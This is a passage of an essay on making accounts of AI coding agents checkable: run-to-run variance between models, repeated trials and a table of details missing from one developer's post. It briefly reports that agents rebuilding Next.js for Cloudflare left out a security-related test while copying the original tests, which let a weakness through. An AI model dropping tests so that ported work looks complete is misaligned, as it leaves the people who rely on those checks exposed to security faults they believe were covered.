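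Publishing the code lets outsiders check a reported success by running it, without having to argue about whether the engineers were competent. *Let's talk about LLMs* describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites, with agents reviewing much of the work. The first public version couldn't run even the default Next.js application. Outsiders also found security holes, and traced one weakness to a test the agents had left out when they copied over the original project's tests. The missing test checked what happened when a security-related file was incomplete.

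The strongest check is for someone else to try the same task. One of bjackman's defenders asked an advocate to "Tell me your setup" and offered to supply a task that it would fail at. The people who replied talked about models and frustration, but none gave a setup. The defender later said all the major models had failed at one such task, building a viewer for formatted text that automatically indents each level of heading. Anyone in the thread could have tried this in a few minutes, and either success or failure would have been more informative than another comment about skill.

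One attempt isn't enough, though, because the same model can do well and then badly on the same task. Luu ran small tests in which various OpenAI models had to speed up a piece of code. For one configuration, the standard deviation between runs was 0.075, where 1.0 means no change in speed. The averages of the best and worst configurations differed by only 0.069. If all of them vary about that much, someone who tries the best and the worst once each will get a better result from the worst one about a quarter of the time.

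This could explain many arguments. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Luu saw some people say it was worse than GPT-5.4 because it overthought problems, and others say it was so much better that it cost less to use. Three small tests were enough to support each claim on some task. Luu compares people who pick a favourite model after one good result to superstitious gamblers.

A few repetitions can still settle a large disagreement. Suppose an advocate says an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a certain kind of task, while a sceptic says 30%. The probability that three separate attempts all fail is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, if the advocate is right, and 0.7³, or about one in three, if the sceptic is right. The attempts need to be new ones, made by people who haven't seen the earlier failures.

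### Facts that make a report checkable

The table lists a few facts that make a report much more useful to readers and shows how many of them bjackman's original post included.

| Fact | What bjackman wrote |
|---|---|
| Date | 26 May 2025 |
| Tool and exact model | Three tools; one model forgotten, one misnamed, one not given |
| Size, age and language of the codebase | Nothing |
| Whether the agent had written instructions and could run the tests | Nothing about instructions; had to remind it about the tests |
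| The task | "Core work", without an example |
| Number of attempts, and how many were usable | "Almost never" any success |
| What counted as success | Code the writer would maintain and sign |
| Time with the tool, including checking, and expected time by hand | Longer with the tool; no figures |
| How long the code has been in use, and any faults since | Nothing; little of it got that far |
| A transcript, a pull request or a task others can try | Nothing |

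The post clearly gives the date and what would have counted as success, which many reports leave out. It also describes what the tools did well, so it is hard to dismiss the writer as someone who simply dislikes AI. But it doesn't give readers enough information to tell whether the weak model, the missing instructions or the codebase caused the problems. Most of the strangers who guessed at the cause chose the explanation that fitted their own experience.

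A few more sentences would have made bjackman's account more useful. To take an invented example, bjackman might have written that in one week Cursor, with a named model, attempted eight bug fixes in a ten-year-old C++ codebase of 400,000 lines, with a page of instructions and the ability to run the tests. Two fixes were good enough to merge, and the eight attempts took eleven hours, compared with perhaps seven by hand. An engineer could record real figures like these in a text file while working, and someone with a newer model could then try the same eight bugs. The estimate of seven hours would still be the least reliable figure, because the developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI had affected their speed.

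Engineers at large companies usually can't publish their code or their transcripts. They can sometimes build a small public example on which the tool fails in the same way, as programmers do when they report a bug in someone else's software. That won't work if the agent fails because the codebase is huge and full of unwritten rules. In that case, the best person to repeat the task is a colleague who gets good results from the tool and has access to the same repository.
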